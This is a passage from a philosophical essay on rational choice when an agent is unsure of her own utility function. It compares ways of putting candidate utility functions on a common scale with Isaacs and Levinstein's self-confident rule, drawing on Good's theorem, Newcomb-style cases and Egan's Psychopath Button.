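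The patient's answers can change which treatment she should have. Suppose that treatment X scores 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for side effects, treatment Y scores 0.5 for speed and 0.9 for side effects, and she is 70 per cent confident in the second candidate. If she averages the functions as first written, Y scores 0.64 and X scores 0.59. On the common scale, X scores higher, at 0.555 to Y's 0.535, because differences on the second candidate now count for half as much. Boutilier's method would have recommended Y, because both candidates had the same best and worst outcomes.

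The method also works for the fruit buyer. Suppose the best pair is a banana with a taste for bananas, and the worst is a banana with a distaste for them. If eating an apple, whichever taste she has, is as good as an even chance of the best or worst pair, then k = 1. This agrees with Houlding's figures, in which an apple is worth 1 and a banana 0 or 2. If the apple is as good as a one-in-four chance of the best pair and otherwise the worst, then k = 3.

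It isn't obvious what these comparisons mean. The agent cannot choose her state of mind, so nobody could offer her a gamble with it as a prize. Houlding replies that ordinary decision theory also relies on hypothetical choices, because completeness requires preferences between all gambles, including ones nobody will offer. This answers only part of the worry. When she considers a far-fetched gamble on holidays, she can consult her preferences about holidays. But in these comparisons the prizes include the preferences themselves, and it is unclear which preferences she should use to rank them.

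The comparison is easy for the buyer who is unsure only of how bananas taste, because she already has preferences over tastes. For her, "a banana with a taste for bananas" means eating something soft and sweet. She can rank that against an apple, and she could even take the same gamble with other foods. The comparison is difficult only for people who might know everything about an outcome and still not know how much they want it.

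To put two candidate utility functions on one scale, the patient only needs to judge how much more the better treatment would matter to her on one than on the other. She doesn't have to decide which tastes would be better to have. Suppose she admires people who care only about getting well quickly, and would like to be one of them. Her admiration may raise the value of every pairing of an outcome with that state of mind. If it raises them all by the same amount, it shifts the zero point of that utility function without changing its units, so it doesn't affect which treatment she should choose.

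People do make judgements like this. Someone may say that if she turns out to prefer the orchestra to the hospice, she will prefer it only slightly, but that if she prefers the hospice, she will prefer it strongly. On a realist view she is estimating the strength of her desires, and she may be right or wrong. Constructivists have more trouble making sense of her judgement. If preferences are dispositions to choose, she probably has none between gambles that could never be on offer, so she has to stipulate k. If they are overall comparative judgements, she can have preferences between such gambles, but they may be vague. She may only be able to say that k is between 0.5 and 5. If she is 90 per cent confident in u_A, that range is precise enough to decide a single lunch, because she should buy the apple unless k is above 9. At 60 per cent confidence the threshold is 1.5, which falls within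 her range, so her judgement doesn't settle what she should buy.

Houlding also acknowledges that to rank every pair of outcome and state of mind, the agent would have to know more about her preferences than the standard theory requires, which removes much of the reason for a theory of uncertain preferences. For complicated problems, he instead chooses candidate utility functions with suitable properties, which leaves the choice of scale to the modeller.

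### Measuring against something familiar

To make the comparisons easier, Houlding suggests describing the states of mind in words. In one, bananas are as nice as the buyer's favourite food, and in another they are as bad as her least favourite. Although Houlding doesn't claim this, the descriptions also place the banana on a scale she already has, provided she is sure how much she likes her favourite and least favourite foods.

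She can do the same with the apple, since she has eaten apples and gone without lunch often enough to know how much better the apple is. If u_A and u_B differ only over bananas, the difference between an apple and no lunch is the same on both and can serve as the unit. Houlding's figures then mean that a banana is either no better than going hungry or better by twice as much as an apple is. This seems to me the most convincing way to fix the scale, but it depends on her doubts being confined to some outcomes. The patient is unsure how to weigh recovery against side effects, and the treatments differ in nothing else. She would have to find something outside the choice, such as a week's salary, whose importance to her does not depend on how recovery and side effects should be weighed.

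Money is the obvious common unit. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, mention work by Schenone that identifies an agent's beliefs about her tastes by assuming that money has the same utility under all of them. Suppose the buyer would pay 20p extra for an apple over a banana on u_A, and 60p extra for a banana over an apple on u_B. If a penny is worth the same on both, k = 3. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* preferred this method to any that relied on extreme outcomes, since most decisions concern small changes, but noted that it can give absurd results for a candidate on which the agent hardly cares about money. If a penny were worth almost nothing to the buyer on u_B, she would pay a great many pennies for a banana over an apple, even if she liked bananas only slightly more. Using the penny as the unit would then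 give u_B an enormous weight.

The outcomes used to set the scale can determine which utility function prevails. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, discuss an agent who is unsure whether to rank populations by their total or their average wellbeing. If the stakes are set equal under both theories for worlds containing one person, they will be far larger under the total view in nearly every real decision, and that view will almost always prevail. If they are set equal for worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view will prevail instead. The choice could also matter to a buyer whose candidate utility functions differ about money as well as fruit. Setting the apple's value equal on both functions might make k equal to 1, while setting the penny's value equal might make it 3. She would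 need some reason to believe that either the apple or the penny really was worth the same to her on both functions.

### Giving every candidate the same spread

If nothing outside the candidates fixes the scale, we might try to construct one from the candidates. Armstrong considers several ways to do this. Range normalisation rescales each candidate so that its best and worst options are 1 apart. Mean–max normalisation puts the best option 1 above the average of the options. Variance normalisation gives every candidate a variance of 1 across the options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* gives an attractive interpretation of mean–max normalisation. The gap between the best option and the average is the most utility that an agent who knew nothing about its own utility function, and therefore chose at random, would give up to learn it.

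In a shop that sells one kind of apple and one kind of banana, all three methods make k equal to 1. Armstrong observes that the methods agree whenever the candidate utility functions are exactly symmetrical, but with only two options they agree whatever the original numbers were. For example, k is still 1 for a buyer who is sure that she either strongly prefers bananas or slightly prefers apples. Under all three methods, she should buy whichever fruit she is more likely to prefer, even though she knows that one preference would be much stronger than the other.

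Her choices can therefore form a cycle. Suppose the shop also sells cherries, and she thinks three rankings equally likely: apple, banana, cherries; banana, cherries, apple; and cherries, apple, banana. If she normalises separately for each pair of fruits, she chooses the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherries, and the cherries over the apple, each time with two of the three rankings in favour. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method of this type produces such cycles if the agent applies it separately to each decision.

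Separate normalisation can also leave her worse off on every candidate. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation and several other rules for moral uncertainty have this defect. In a simple case, the buyer is sure that she loves exactly one of apples, bananas and cherries, but has no idea which. The fruit she loves is worth 10, the others are worth 0, and a biscuit is worth 1. On Monday she can have an apple or a biscuit, on Tuesday a banana or a biscuit, and on Wednesday cherries or a biscuit. Each day, two of the three candidates favour the biscuit, so she takes it. Her total for the week is 3 on every candidate, and it would have been 10 on every candidate if she had taken the fruit each day, so we can tell that she made a mistake without using a common scale.

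She can avoid both problems by normalising once, over all the options she might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend this, partly because it allows a decision to matter more under one candidate utility function than under another. They admit it is much harder to use, since she would have to know roughly where a banana stands among everything she could ever choose. But it gives a sensible answer when her doubts are confined to a few options. If u_A and u_B agree about careers, friends and holidays, they have the same best and worst options with the same distance between them, so range normalisation preserves the scale they already share.

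Averages and variances also depend on how we count the options. Suppose the shop puts out a second crate of identical apples. The three options are now worth 1, 1 and 0 on u_A, and 0, 0 and 1 on u_B. The best option is 1/3 above the average on u_A and 2/3 above it on u_B, so mean–max normalisation gives u_A twice the weight of u_B. A buyer who is 60 per cent confident of preferring bananas should now buy an apple, although she has no new kind of fruit to choose.

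Variance normalisation handles that example, but it fails in other cases. Suppose the shop sells one apple, one banana and one pear, and the pear is worth 0 on u_A and 0.5 on u_B. Under variance normalisation, a buyer who is 55 per cent confident of u_A should choose the apple. But if the shop stocks ten identical pears instead of one, the variances change, k rises from about 1.15 to 1.35, and she should choose the banana.

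Weighting the options could avoid double counting. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting them by the agent's credences, before she has any evidence, about which options she will face. The result then depends on those credences, which are unrelated to how much she likes fruit. Armstrong had favoured mean–max, but in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) he concedes that the random policy it relies on is not very well defined.

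Range normalisation ignores duplicates, and it is the only method Armstrong compares that passes all his tests. Another test concerns irrelevant information. Suppose the shop has fruit on some days and cake on others, and on fruit days the buyer notices whether the next bus is red or blue. Her possible policies now include buying an apple after a red bus and a banana after a blue one. Mixed policies like this lower the average variance of her fruit lunches without affecting the cake, so variance normalisation gives more weight to candidates under which she cares mainly about fruit. The range does not change, because her best policy is still to buy the best fruit after either bus.

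Cotton-Barratt and colleagues nevertheless reject range normalisation, because it gives too much influence to any candidate that assigns only two values to outcomes. Their example is a woman who has 1 per cent confidence that lying is absolutely wrong, and must decide whether to lie to a murderer to save her family. On the range scale, the lie is as bad as the worst outcome her other moral theory allows for, ten billion lives of agony. The argument also applies to tastes. Suppose the buyer gives a 1 per cent chance to a candidate that rates all organic food as perfect and all other food as worthless. Under range normalisation, she should choose an organic banana over an ordinary apple even if she is 99 per cent confident of preferring the apple, as long as she prefers it by less than a hundredth of the distance between the best and worst food. Variance normalisation reduces the influence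 of such a candidate, because a function with only two values has a large variance for its range.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge these methods by whether they give equally probable theories an equal say, and so tentatively favour variance. They disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. Its relevance to an agent's own utility functions is even less clear. Fairness might require giving two people an equal say, but if only one of the candidate functions is hers, giving another less weight wrongs no one. If she has evidence about how strong her desires would be on each, equalising the spread discards it. Suppose the woman writing her will thinks it slightly more likely that she prefers the orchestra, but expects that if she prefers the hospice, her preference is much stronger. If she normalised over her two possible wills, she would have to leave her money to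 the orchestra.

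## Should the agent condition on the utility function it actually has?

Averaging gives weight to every candidate utility function, although at most one of them is the agent's own. Suppose the fruit buyer is 90 per cent confident of u_A but in fact has u_B. If a unit of utility counts the same on both functions, she should buy the apple according to the mean utility function. She should buy the banana under a rule that uses her actual utility function, however sure she is that she prefers apples. Isaacs and Levinstein (*Mind*, 2024) go further and think she should act as if she were certain of her actual utilities, credences and options.

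### The decision situation

Isaacs and Levinstein begin with a set Ω of worlds that the agent has not ruled out. In an ordinary decision problem, only her surroundings differ from one world to another. Here she differs too. At each world ω she has a credence function c_ω, a utility function u_ω and a set of available acts A_ω, and these make up her decision situation:

d(ω) = ⟨c_ω, u_ω, A_ω⟩.

Worlds that share a decision situation form a cell, written [D = d(ω)], and every world belongs to exactly one cell.

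Timothy Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it obtains, the agent can know that it does. Isaacs and Levinstein deny that decision situations are luminous, but they think decision theory can still recommend actions. The ordinary rule, as they state it, requires the agent to maximize the expected value of u_ω according to c_ω. These are her actual utilities and credences, and she need not know either. The rule therefore already requires our buyer to choose the banana.

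They mention in a note that a theory could instead use a mix of the utility functions from different worlds, as averaging does, but set this aside as irrelevant to their argument. Using a mix affects what the buyer chooses for lunch, however, and as we will see, it also matters to one of their main arguments.

### A bet on one's own tastes

The ordinary rule can go wrong when the agent's own state affects what she will get. Suppose the buyer has u_B but gives u_A a probability of one half. Someone offers her a bet that wins her $2 if she has u_A and loses her $1 if she has u_B. If a dollar is worth one unit on both functions, accepting has an expected utility of

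½·2 + ½·(−1) = 0.5.

The ordinary rule therefore tells her to accept, and so does averaging. She then loses a dollar.

People often lose bets that they were right to make. If the agent had bet on dry weather at the same odds and it had rained, we could put her loss down to bad luck, because she could have had the same credences, utilities and options in a world where it stayed dry. But there is no world in which she has u_B and wins a bet that she has u_A. Isaacs and Levinstein's example has the same structure. Jane is 50 per cent confident that it will rain, but only 50 per cent confident that this is her credence. She accepts a bet that pays her $2 if her credence is not 50 per cent and costs her $1 if it is.

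They think a rational agent would refuse such bets, and they propose a principle called Anti-Futility, which forbids choosing A over B if A must turn out worse than B given the agent's actual decision situation. This is more demanding than the dominance principle, which forbids A only if it is worse in every world. Accepting the bet on u_A isn't worse in every world, since the buyer would gain $2 in the worlds where she has u_A. Those worlds don't count under Anti-Futility because her decision situation is different there.

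To satisfy Anti-Futility, Isaacs and Levinstein condition the agent's credences on her actual decision situation. If c and u are her actual credence and utility functions at ω, the self-confident rule tells her to choose the available act a that maximizes

Σ c(ω′ | D = d(ω))·u(a,ω′),

where the sum runs over all worlds ω′. Given her actual decision situation, the probability that the buyer has u_A is 0. Accepting the bet is therefore worth −1, and the rule tells her to decline. If she had u_A, accepting would be worth 2 and the rule would tell her to accept. Her doubts about her tastes make no difference in either case. The rule would even have her pay 99 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if she has u_B.

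Conditioning changes nothing on questions unconnected with her decision situation, such as tomorrow's weather, and the two rules agree. They can disagree in ordinary cases, however, even when neither choice is sure to turn out worse. Houlding's customer can have chocolate cake, worth 0.6 to her, or visit the second shop, whose owner is 80 per cent likely to guess whether she prefers carrot cake or sponge. Suppose she prefers carrot cake but thinks she is equally likely to prefer sponge, and so gives carrot cake an even chance of being on offer. On the ordinary rule, which uses her actual utilities, the second shop is worth 0.5, so she should buy chocolate cake. But given that she prefers carrot cake, the chance that the owner will offer it is 0.8, so on the self-confident rule she should go to the second shop. Averaging, as we saw, also favours the second shop if she takes account of the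 owner's skill.

| Rule | Apple or banana | Bet on u_A | Cake shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the candidates | Apple | Accept | Second |
| Actual utilities, ordinary credences | Banana | Accept | Chocolate |
| Self-confident rule | Banana | Decline | Second |

The self-confident rule also conditions on which acts are actually available. Isaacs and Levinstein describe someone who thinks A is better if he can choose only A or B, but B is better if he can also choose C. For example, a diner might order salmon at most restaurants, but steak at any restaurant that could also serve him snails, because he takes snails as a sign of a good kitchen. If he is nearly sure that he can't have snails, the ordinary rule is likely to recommend the salmon. But if he can in fact have them, the self-confident rule recommends the steak.

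### Jane's sure loss

The buyer who bet on u_A would have won if her tastes had been different. Isaacs and Levinstein also describe a version of Jane who loses money in every possible world. Her credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she is 50 per cent confident of each. There are four worlds, and her credences in them depend on which situation she is in:

| | Rain, her credence is 0.6 | Rain, her credence is 0.4 | No rain, her credence is 0.6 | No rain, her credence is 0.4 |
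|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane at 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Jane at 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Someone offers her the same two tickets in all four worlds, for 25 cents each. Ticket 1 pays $1 if it rains and her credence in rain is 0.4. Ticket 2 pays $1 if it doesn't rain and her credence in rain is 0.6. If her credence is 0.6, she gives ticket 1 a 30 per cent chance of winning and ticket 2 a 20 per cent chance, so she buys only ticket 1, which pays only if her credence is 0.4. If her credence is 0.4, she buys only ticket 2, which pays only if her credence is 0.6, so she loses 25 cents whichever world she is in.

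A conventional Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Jane would never buy such a set, because her credences obey the laws of probability in both situations. She loses because she makes different purchases in different worlds, and in each world she buys the wrong ticket.

The self-confident rule reverses her purchases. If her credence in rain is 0.6, ticket 1 cannot win, and ticket 2 wins if it stays dry, which has probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 given her situation. She buys ticket 2 and expects to gain 15 cents. If her credence is 0.4, she buys ticket 1 and again expects to gain 15 cents.

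Jane is vulnerable because she neither knows her credences nor trusts them. When her credence in rain is 0.4, she thinks rain would be only 40 per cent likely even if her credence were 0.6. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even people who are badly wrong about their own beliefs need not face a sure loss, provided that their beliefs fit suitably with what they think those beliefs are. Isaacs and Levinstein likewise accept that an agent can avoid a sure loss from a fixed set of offers like Jane's by trusting her own opinions enough, but reply that she may have good reason not to, since her credences may be as hard for her to discern as a stranger's.

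An example using figures from *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that Anti-Futility is stricter than this. Suppose the fruit buyer is 90 per cent confident of u_A if she has u_A, and 80 per cent confident of u_B if she has u_B. No one could guarantee a profit by making her the same offers in both situations. But if she has u_A, she will pay 5 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if she has u_B. She cannot win, so she violates Anti-Futility, although the same policy would have gained her 95 cents if she had u_B. A defender of the ordinary rule can reasonably accept the 5-cent loss as a result of following a good policy.

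### Good's theorem

Isaacs and Levinstein also argue that an agent who follows the ordinary rule should expect to do better by following theirs. They rely on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. If we divide the possible worlds into cells E that do not overlap, then

Σ_E c(E)·max_a EU(a | E) ≥ max_a EU(a).

The left side is the expected utility of choosing the best act in each cell, and the right side is the expected utility of the best single act for all cells. The left side cannot be lower, because an agent that chooses separately for each cell can still choose the same act in all of them. It is higher unless one act is best in every cell to which the agent gives positive probability.

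Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that wants to maximize total income can do at least as well by giving each state the tax regime that is best for it as by imposing one regime on the whole country. This might not be true if the government also cared about equality between states. Similarly, the theorem fails for agents whose dislike of risk leads them to violate the independence condition. Isaacs and Levinstein consider only agents who maximize expected utility, so this restriction does not affect their argument.

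The 0.4 that the buyer stood to gain by learning her tastes before tomorrow's lunch was one instance of this. The theorem requires only that the agent's act depend on which cell is actual. Nobody has to learn which cell that is, although people usually take the theorem to show that free information is worth having. Ahmed and Salow give the example of programming a computer to place a bet that depends on what a coin is made of, even if the programmer will never find out. They defend a principle called Conditionality, according to which agents should make their acts depend on the answer to a question whenever they can do so for free. An agent who uses the self-confident rule seems to satisfy this principle for the question "What is my decision situation?".

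### Which utility function should judge the rule?

Good's theorem uses a single utility function throughout, but a buyer following the self-confident rule acts on u_A in worlds where she has u_A and on u_B in worlds where she has u_B. Whether she should expect to do well by following the rule therefore depends on which function we use to judge the results.

Suppose we use u_B, the function she actually has. She is 90 per cent confident of u_A, so she thinks the rule will probably give her an apple. By u_B, an apple is worth 0 and a banana 1, so following the rule has an expected utility of only 0.1, while buying a banana whatever her tastes has an expected utility of 1. Good's theorem still holds, but it supports choosing the best option by u_B in every cell, and the self-confident rule does this only in the actual cell.

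We could instead judge each world by the utility function she has in it. The rule then gives her a fruit worth 1 in every world, so its expected utility is 1. Always buying apples has an expected utility of 0.9, and always buying bananas has 0.1. Good's theorem now applies, because each act has a definite value in each world.

This version of the argument does not require a common scale. If a unit on u_B counts for k times as much as a unit on u_A, the rule's expected utility is 0.9 + 0.1k. For any positive k, that is more than always buying apples (0.9) or always buying bananas (0.1k). Because the rule picks the best fruit in each cell by that cell's standard, changing the units or the probabilities cannot make it worse than the alternatives. Averaging does require a value for k.

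The appropriate standard depends on what the agent cares about. If the buyer wants to enjoy her lunch, it makes sense to judge the apple by how much she would enjoy it in worlds where she prefers apples. But suppose the woman writing her will actually cares more about the hospice than the orchestra. She may want the hospice to have her money even in worlds where she would have cared more about the orchestra, because she wants patients to get better care, and they would need it just as much in those worlds. By her actual values, a rule that selects the orchestra in those worlds is mistaken there. The rule does select the hospice in the actual world, but so does the ordinary rule applied to her actual utilities.

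### Credences that differ as well

A similar problem arises when the agent's credences differ between worlds, as Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge in a note. Any particular credence function expects its own conditional version to make decisions at least as good as its own. But your credence function, whatever it is, does not always expect this of whichever credence function you have, conditioned on your decision situation.

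Jane's table shows how the two claims can come apart. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.4, and she can bet a dollar on rain at even odds. If her credence were 0.6, the self-confident rule would tell her to accept, because rain has a probability of 0.6 given that situation and those credences. By her actual credences, however, rain would be only 40 per cent likely in that situation, so she would want to decline there too. From where she stands, following the rule in whatever situation she is in has an expected value of

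0.2·1 + 0.3·(−1) = −0.1,

whereas never betting is worth 0. The ordinary rule does no better, because it also tells her to accept at 0.6 and decline at 0.4. So the example gives her no reason to prefer the ordinary rule. It just shows that she can't use Good's theorem to conclude that following the self-confident rule is at least as good as never betting.

Dorst and colleagues studied the more general question of when you should let someone else's credences, or your own, whatever they happen to be, decide for you. Their results imply that an agent who is unsure only of her credences should be willing to leave every decision to the self-confident rule exactly when she satisfies a principle called New Reflection. The principle says that, on the supposition that she has certain credences, she must adopt those credences conditioned on the fact that they are hers. Jane violates it because, when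 her credence in rain is 0.4, she considers rain only 40 per cent likely on the supposition that her credence is 0.6, and the principle requires 60 per cent.

An agent can satisfy New Reflection and still face a sure loss under the ordinary rule. In another example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, there are only two worlds. The buyer has u_A in one and u_B in the other, and in each she is 80 per cent confident that she has the other function. If she can bet at even odds on either function, she will always bet on the wrong one under the ordinary rule. Conditioning on her decision situation leaves only one world in each case, so New Reflection holds automatically. If money is worth the same to her in both worlds, Good's theorem then supports the self-confident rule without qualification, and she wins every time by following it.

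### When the choice is evidence about the agent

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent's acts have no bearing on which world is actual. Suppose an eccentric has put $1 million in a sealed box if the buyer prefers bananas, and has left it empty if she prefers apples. She thinks she is equally likely to prefer either fruit. She may take the box alone, or the box and $1,000. Ninety per cent of people who take the box alone prefer bananas, and 90 per cent of those who take both prefer apples.

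Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good an outcome the agent should expect, given that she chooses it. Taking the box alone is then worth 0.9·$1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1·$1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theory, its main rival, counts only what the act would cause. Under this theory, she should take both, since her choice cannot change what is in the box.

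Under the self-confident version of evidential decision theory, she should also take both. Once we condition on her actual utility function, her choice is no longer evidence about whether she prefers bananas. Taking both gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if she does, and $1,000 instead of nothing if she doesn't. The average over the two cells is $501,000. This is less than the $900,000 that ordinary evidential decision theory assigns to taking the box alone, so Good's inequality fails.

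This case is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills the box according to what she expects the agent to choose. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* uses the original problem to show that evidential decision theory can imply that the agent shouldn't take a free look inside the box. Some of the paper's other counterexamples don't count against the self-confident rule, because they depend on the agent learning something. For instance, someone might reasonably avoid finding out who the villain is before reading a crime novel, but the rule only conditions her credences in a formula, so she doesn't find out.

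Another of Schwarz's cases, directed at causal decision theory, does not depend on learning. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take with no evidence about their contents, and has put $1 in that box. A friend then offers her a note saying which box has the dollar, and she is 90 per cent confident that it is right. If she doesn't read the note, she can expect to get the dollar. If she reads it and follows it, her expected gain is 90 cents, and it is the same if she hands the note unread to a machine that follows it for her.

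Isaacs and Levinstein accept that Good's theorem gives no guarantee in cases of this kind, but they still recommend conditional credences. If unconditional credences are better according to evidential or causal decision theory, they think this only shows that the theory is irrational. They reason that, on any standard measure of accuracy, an agent must expect her credences to be at least as accurate after conditioning on a truth, and they find it hard to believe that more accurate credences could be worse to act on.

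This is unlikely to persuade an evidential decision theorist. She can agree that the conditional credences are more accurate about what is in the box, but she rejects a calculation in which taking the box alone no longer counts as good news, because that was her reason for taking it. Isaacs and Levinstein offer self-confidence as an improvement to both theories, but in this case adopting it would mean accepting her rival's advice.

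Greater accuracy also doesn't always make credences better to act on, as Dorst and colleagues show. In one of their examples, a person gives three worlds probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. By the standard measures, she expects a certain expert to be at least as accurate as she is. Someone then offers a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13 in the three worlds. The expert would accept the bet in every world, but its expected value by the person's own credences is −0.26, so she would rather decide for herself. To reconnect accuracy with good decisions, Dorst and colleagues also count how accurately the expert estimates quantities, such as the payoff of a bet. The example means that Isaacs and Levinstein need more than an appeal to accuracy. It does not refute the self-confident rule, since the expert's credences are not simply the person's own credences conditioned on a truth.

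### Why stop at the decision situation?

Isaacs and Levinstein raise the objection that Good's theorem would support conditioning on any truth. The buyer could expect to do even better if she acted as if she were certain of her exact height, or of next week's winning lottery numbers. They answer that the decision situation is different because standard decision theory already uses the agent's credences, utilities and available acts to work out what she should do, so the self-confident rule needs no new input, whereas conditioning on her height would. They have no objection to adding her height if someone could build an agent whose acts depended on it.

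So it matters what belongs to the buyer's decision situation. We supposed that she was 90 per cent confident of preferring apples but in fact preferred bananas. If she has a settled preference for bananas and is wrong about it, then u_B is part of her decision situation, and under the self-confident rule she should buy the banana. But she may be unsure only of how bananas taste, which, like her height, is not part of her decision situation. Conditioning then leaves her 90 per cent confident of preferring apples, and she should buy the apple under the self-confident rule, just as she should under averaging.

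Houlding assumes that θ stays fixed when she eats the banana, but this doesn't settle which of these he has in mind, because her desires and the taste of bananas are both fixed beforehand. The dieter's case is less ambiguous because cookies are familiar to her, so her mistake is much more likely to be about her own utility function.

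## Can an agent follow a rule that depends on utilities it does not know?

The self-confident rule conditions the agent's credences on her actual decision situation, which includes a utility function she may be wrong about, so she may be unable to work out what she should do. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson objected to rules like this because he thought a guide to action must be "present to the agent's mind". His target was the rule that people should do whatever will have the best results. In his example, a doctor called Jill has three drugs for a patient. The first will relieve his illness without curing it. One of the others will cure him and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. The cure would have the best results, but knowing that doesn't help Jill choose, and she should obviously prescribe the first drug.

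Isaacs and Levinstein raise an extreme form of this objection against their own view. A self-confident agent will bet her life for five cents that her decision situation is what it actually is. Suppose the fruit buyer has u_B but is 90 per cent confident that she has u_A. Someone offers to pay her five cents if she has u_B and to kill her if she has u_A. Under the self-confident rule she should accept, because she actually has u_B and so cannot lose. She will probably expect to die and have no idea why she agreed.

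### Acting on what one doesn't know

Isaacs and Levinstein reply that ordinary expected utility theory does not meet Jackson's standard either. They describe someone who has a high credence that it will rain tomorrow, but very little idea what that credence is. Under the ordinary rule, she should accept a bet on rain at even odds. But she can't work this out from the rule, because she doesn't know what credence to put into it. Fred Feldman makes a related argument in ethics. Some utilitarians turned to expected utility because nobody can know which act will have the best results, and Feldman argues that the change does not solve this problem.

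People can also be wrong about which acts are available. In another of Isaacs and Levinstein's examples, a man sees $100 on the pavement and bends down to get it. His back gives out, and he spends three days in hospital. He could never have picked up the money, so the theory could not have recommended it, but he had no way of knowing that. Schwarz (2020) thinks an agent's options should contain only information she is sure of, which suggests that the man's option was only to try to pick up the money. Isaacs and Levinstein doubt that redescribing the acts will help, since people can be unsure even whether they can press a button. Schwarz also finds the requirement hard to meet, because the options must still be detailed enough to distinguish all the available acts.

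Neither rule is always a guide in Jackson's sense, but the self-confident rule is harder to act on than the ordinary one. The woman who expects rain doesn't have to know her credence for it to affect what she does. Her confidence makes the bet look attractive, so she accepts it, much as people take umbrellas without asking how confident they are. Unknown utilities can work the same way. If the dieter's desire for the cookie is stronger, she follows the ordinary rule by eating it, to her own surprise. The nickel bet is different because the buyer wants to live and is 90 per cent confident that accepting would kill her. To follow the self-confident rule, she would have to act as if she did not have that belief.

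Isaacs and Levinstein also imagine building a robot, Hal, who will never be certain of his own credences and utilities. We can still choose how his acts depend on them, and we should want him to be self-confident. They infer that self-confidence would be good for us too. That may be a reason to want to be that kind of agent, but the buyer isn't designing herself, and wishing that her acts depended on u_B doesn't help her find out what u_B requires.

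Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that a decision theory should permit choosing itself when we use it to choose between decision theories. Isaacs and Levinstein similarly use Good's theorem to argue that an agent who judges by ordinary expected utility should prefer their rule to her own. But Pettigrew explicitly assumes that anyone who uses a theory will pick an option it permits. He mentions that a theory with perfect verdicts might not be worth using if the agent could never discover them, but he sets aside such cases, which include the buyer's.

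An agent could try to guess what the self-confident rule requires, but her mistakes could be expensive. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.55 but she thinks it is 0.6. Under the ordinary rule, she may pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if it rains. The ticket is worth 55 cents by her real credence, so she loses at most 5 cents by her mistake. Under the self-confident rule, a ticket that wins a dollar if she has u_B is worth either a dollar or nothing. If she is wrong about her utility function, she may pay nearly a dollar for a ticket that cannot win.

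A cautious agent would allow for this. If the buyer is unsure only of her utility function, she can work out the value of an act a under the self-confident rule for each candidate, and weight the results by her credences in the candidates:

Σ_θ P(θ)·[Σ_ω P(ω|θ)·u(a,ω|θ)].

But this is just the mean utility of a, allowing for any connection between her tastes and the rest of the world. If she tries to follow the self-confident rule and hedges against errors about what it requires, she ends up averaging the candidate utility functions, so she needs a common scale for them. She also refuses the nickel bet. Averaging doesn't quite meet Jackson's standard, because she may also be unsure of her credences in u_A and u_B, but small errors about those usually do little harm.

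*Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) argues that uncertainty about preferences should play the same role in a decision as uncertainty about facts about the world. This view fits well with averaging. The paper came out before Isaacs and Levinstein's, which appeared online in September 2023. Nobody seems to have published a reply to Isaacs and Levinstein.

### Paul and the button

An agent can follow the self-confident rule without knowing her utility function if the same act is best under every candidate. Isaacs and Levinstein use two well-known problems to argue that this sometimes makes their rule easier to follow than the ordinary one.

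In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button (2007), Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he would far rather live among them than die. He is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it would not make him a psychopath, so causal decision theory apparently implies that he should press it if he is confident enough that he isn't one, even though it would then probably kill him.

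In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, Paul knows his credences but not his utilities. He in fact wants psychopaths dead, provided he isn't one, but he thinks he may well prefer to let them live, and he takes wanting them dead as strong evidence of being a psychopath. Under ordinary causal decision theory he should press the button, but he can't tell that he should, because this depends on which preference he has. Under the self-confident version, he can reason by cases. If he would rather let psychopaths live, he shouldn't press. If he wants them dead, he is probably a psychopath, so he shouldn't press then either.

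To add some numbers, suppose that leaving the button alone is worth 0 to Paul, getting rid of psychopaths is worth 1, and his own death is worth −10. He is only 10 per cent confident that these are his utilities. If they are, he gives himself an even chance of being a psychopath, and otherwise he is sure he isn't one. His overall credence that he is a psychopath is therefore 5 per cent, and pressing the button is worth

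0.95·1 + 0.05·(−10) = 0.45

under the ordinary rule. Given his actual utilities, however, it is worth

0.5·1 + 0.5·(−10) = −4.5.

This works only if Paul is badly mistaken about himself. If he treats the preference as strong evidence that he is a psychopath, he can be confident that he isn't one only if he is fairly sure that he doesn't have the preference.

The argument also requires Paul's preference itself to be evidence that he is a psychopath. Suppose instead that many harmless people want psychopaths dead, but only a psychopath would press the button. Paul could then know his utilities perfectly and still be confident that he is not a psychopath. Conditioning on his utilities would change nothing, and he should press under both versions of causal decision theory. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the Psychopath Button case has many versions and that philosophers don't fully agree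 about any of them.

Some deny that even the original case counts against causal decision theory. According to Schwarz, Paul should become undecided, and unsure whether he is a psychopath. With the numbers above, pressing and not pressing are equally good when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11. Leaning towards pressing gives him evidence that he is one, which raises his credence above 1/11 and makes pressing look worse. Leaning away makes it look better again. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also denies that the case is a counterexample, and Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem and its relatives don't already refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either. Isaacs and Levinstein mention Ahmed's arguments that pressing is sometimes rational. They answer that causal decision theory requires Paul to press in every version,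 so one version in which he shouldn't is enough to refute it, but the theory has no such requirement if Schwarz is right.

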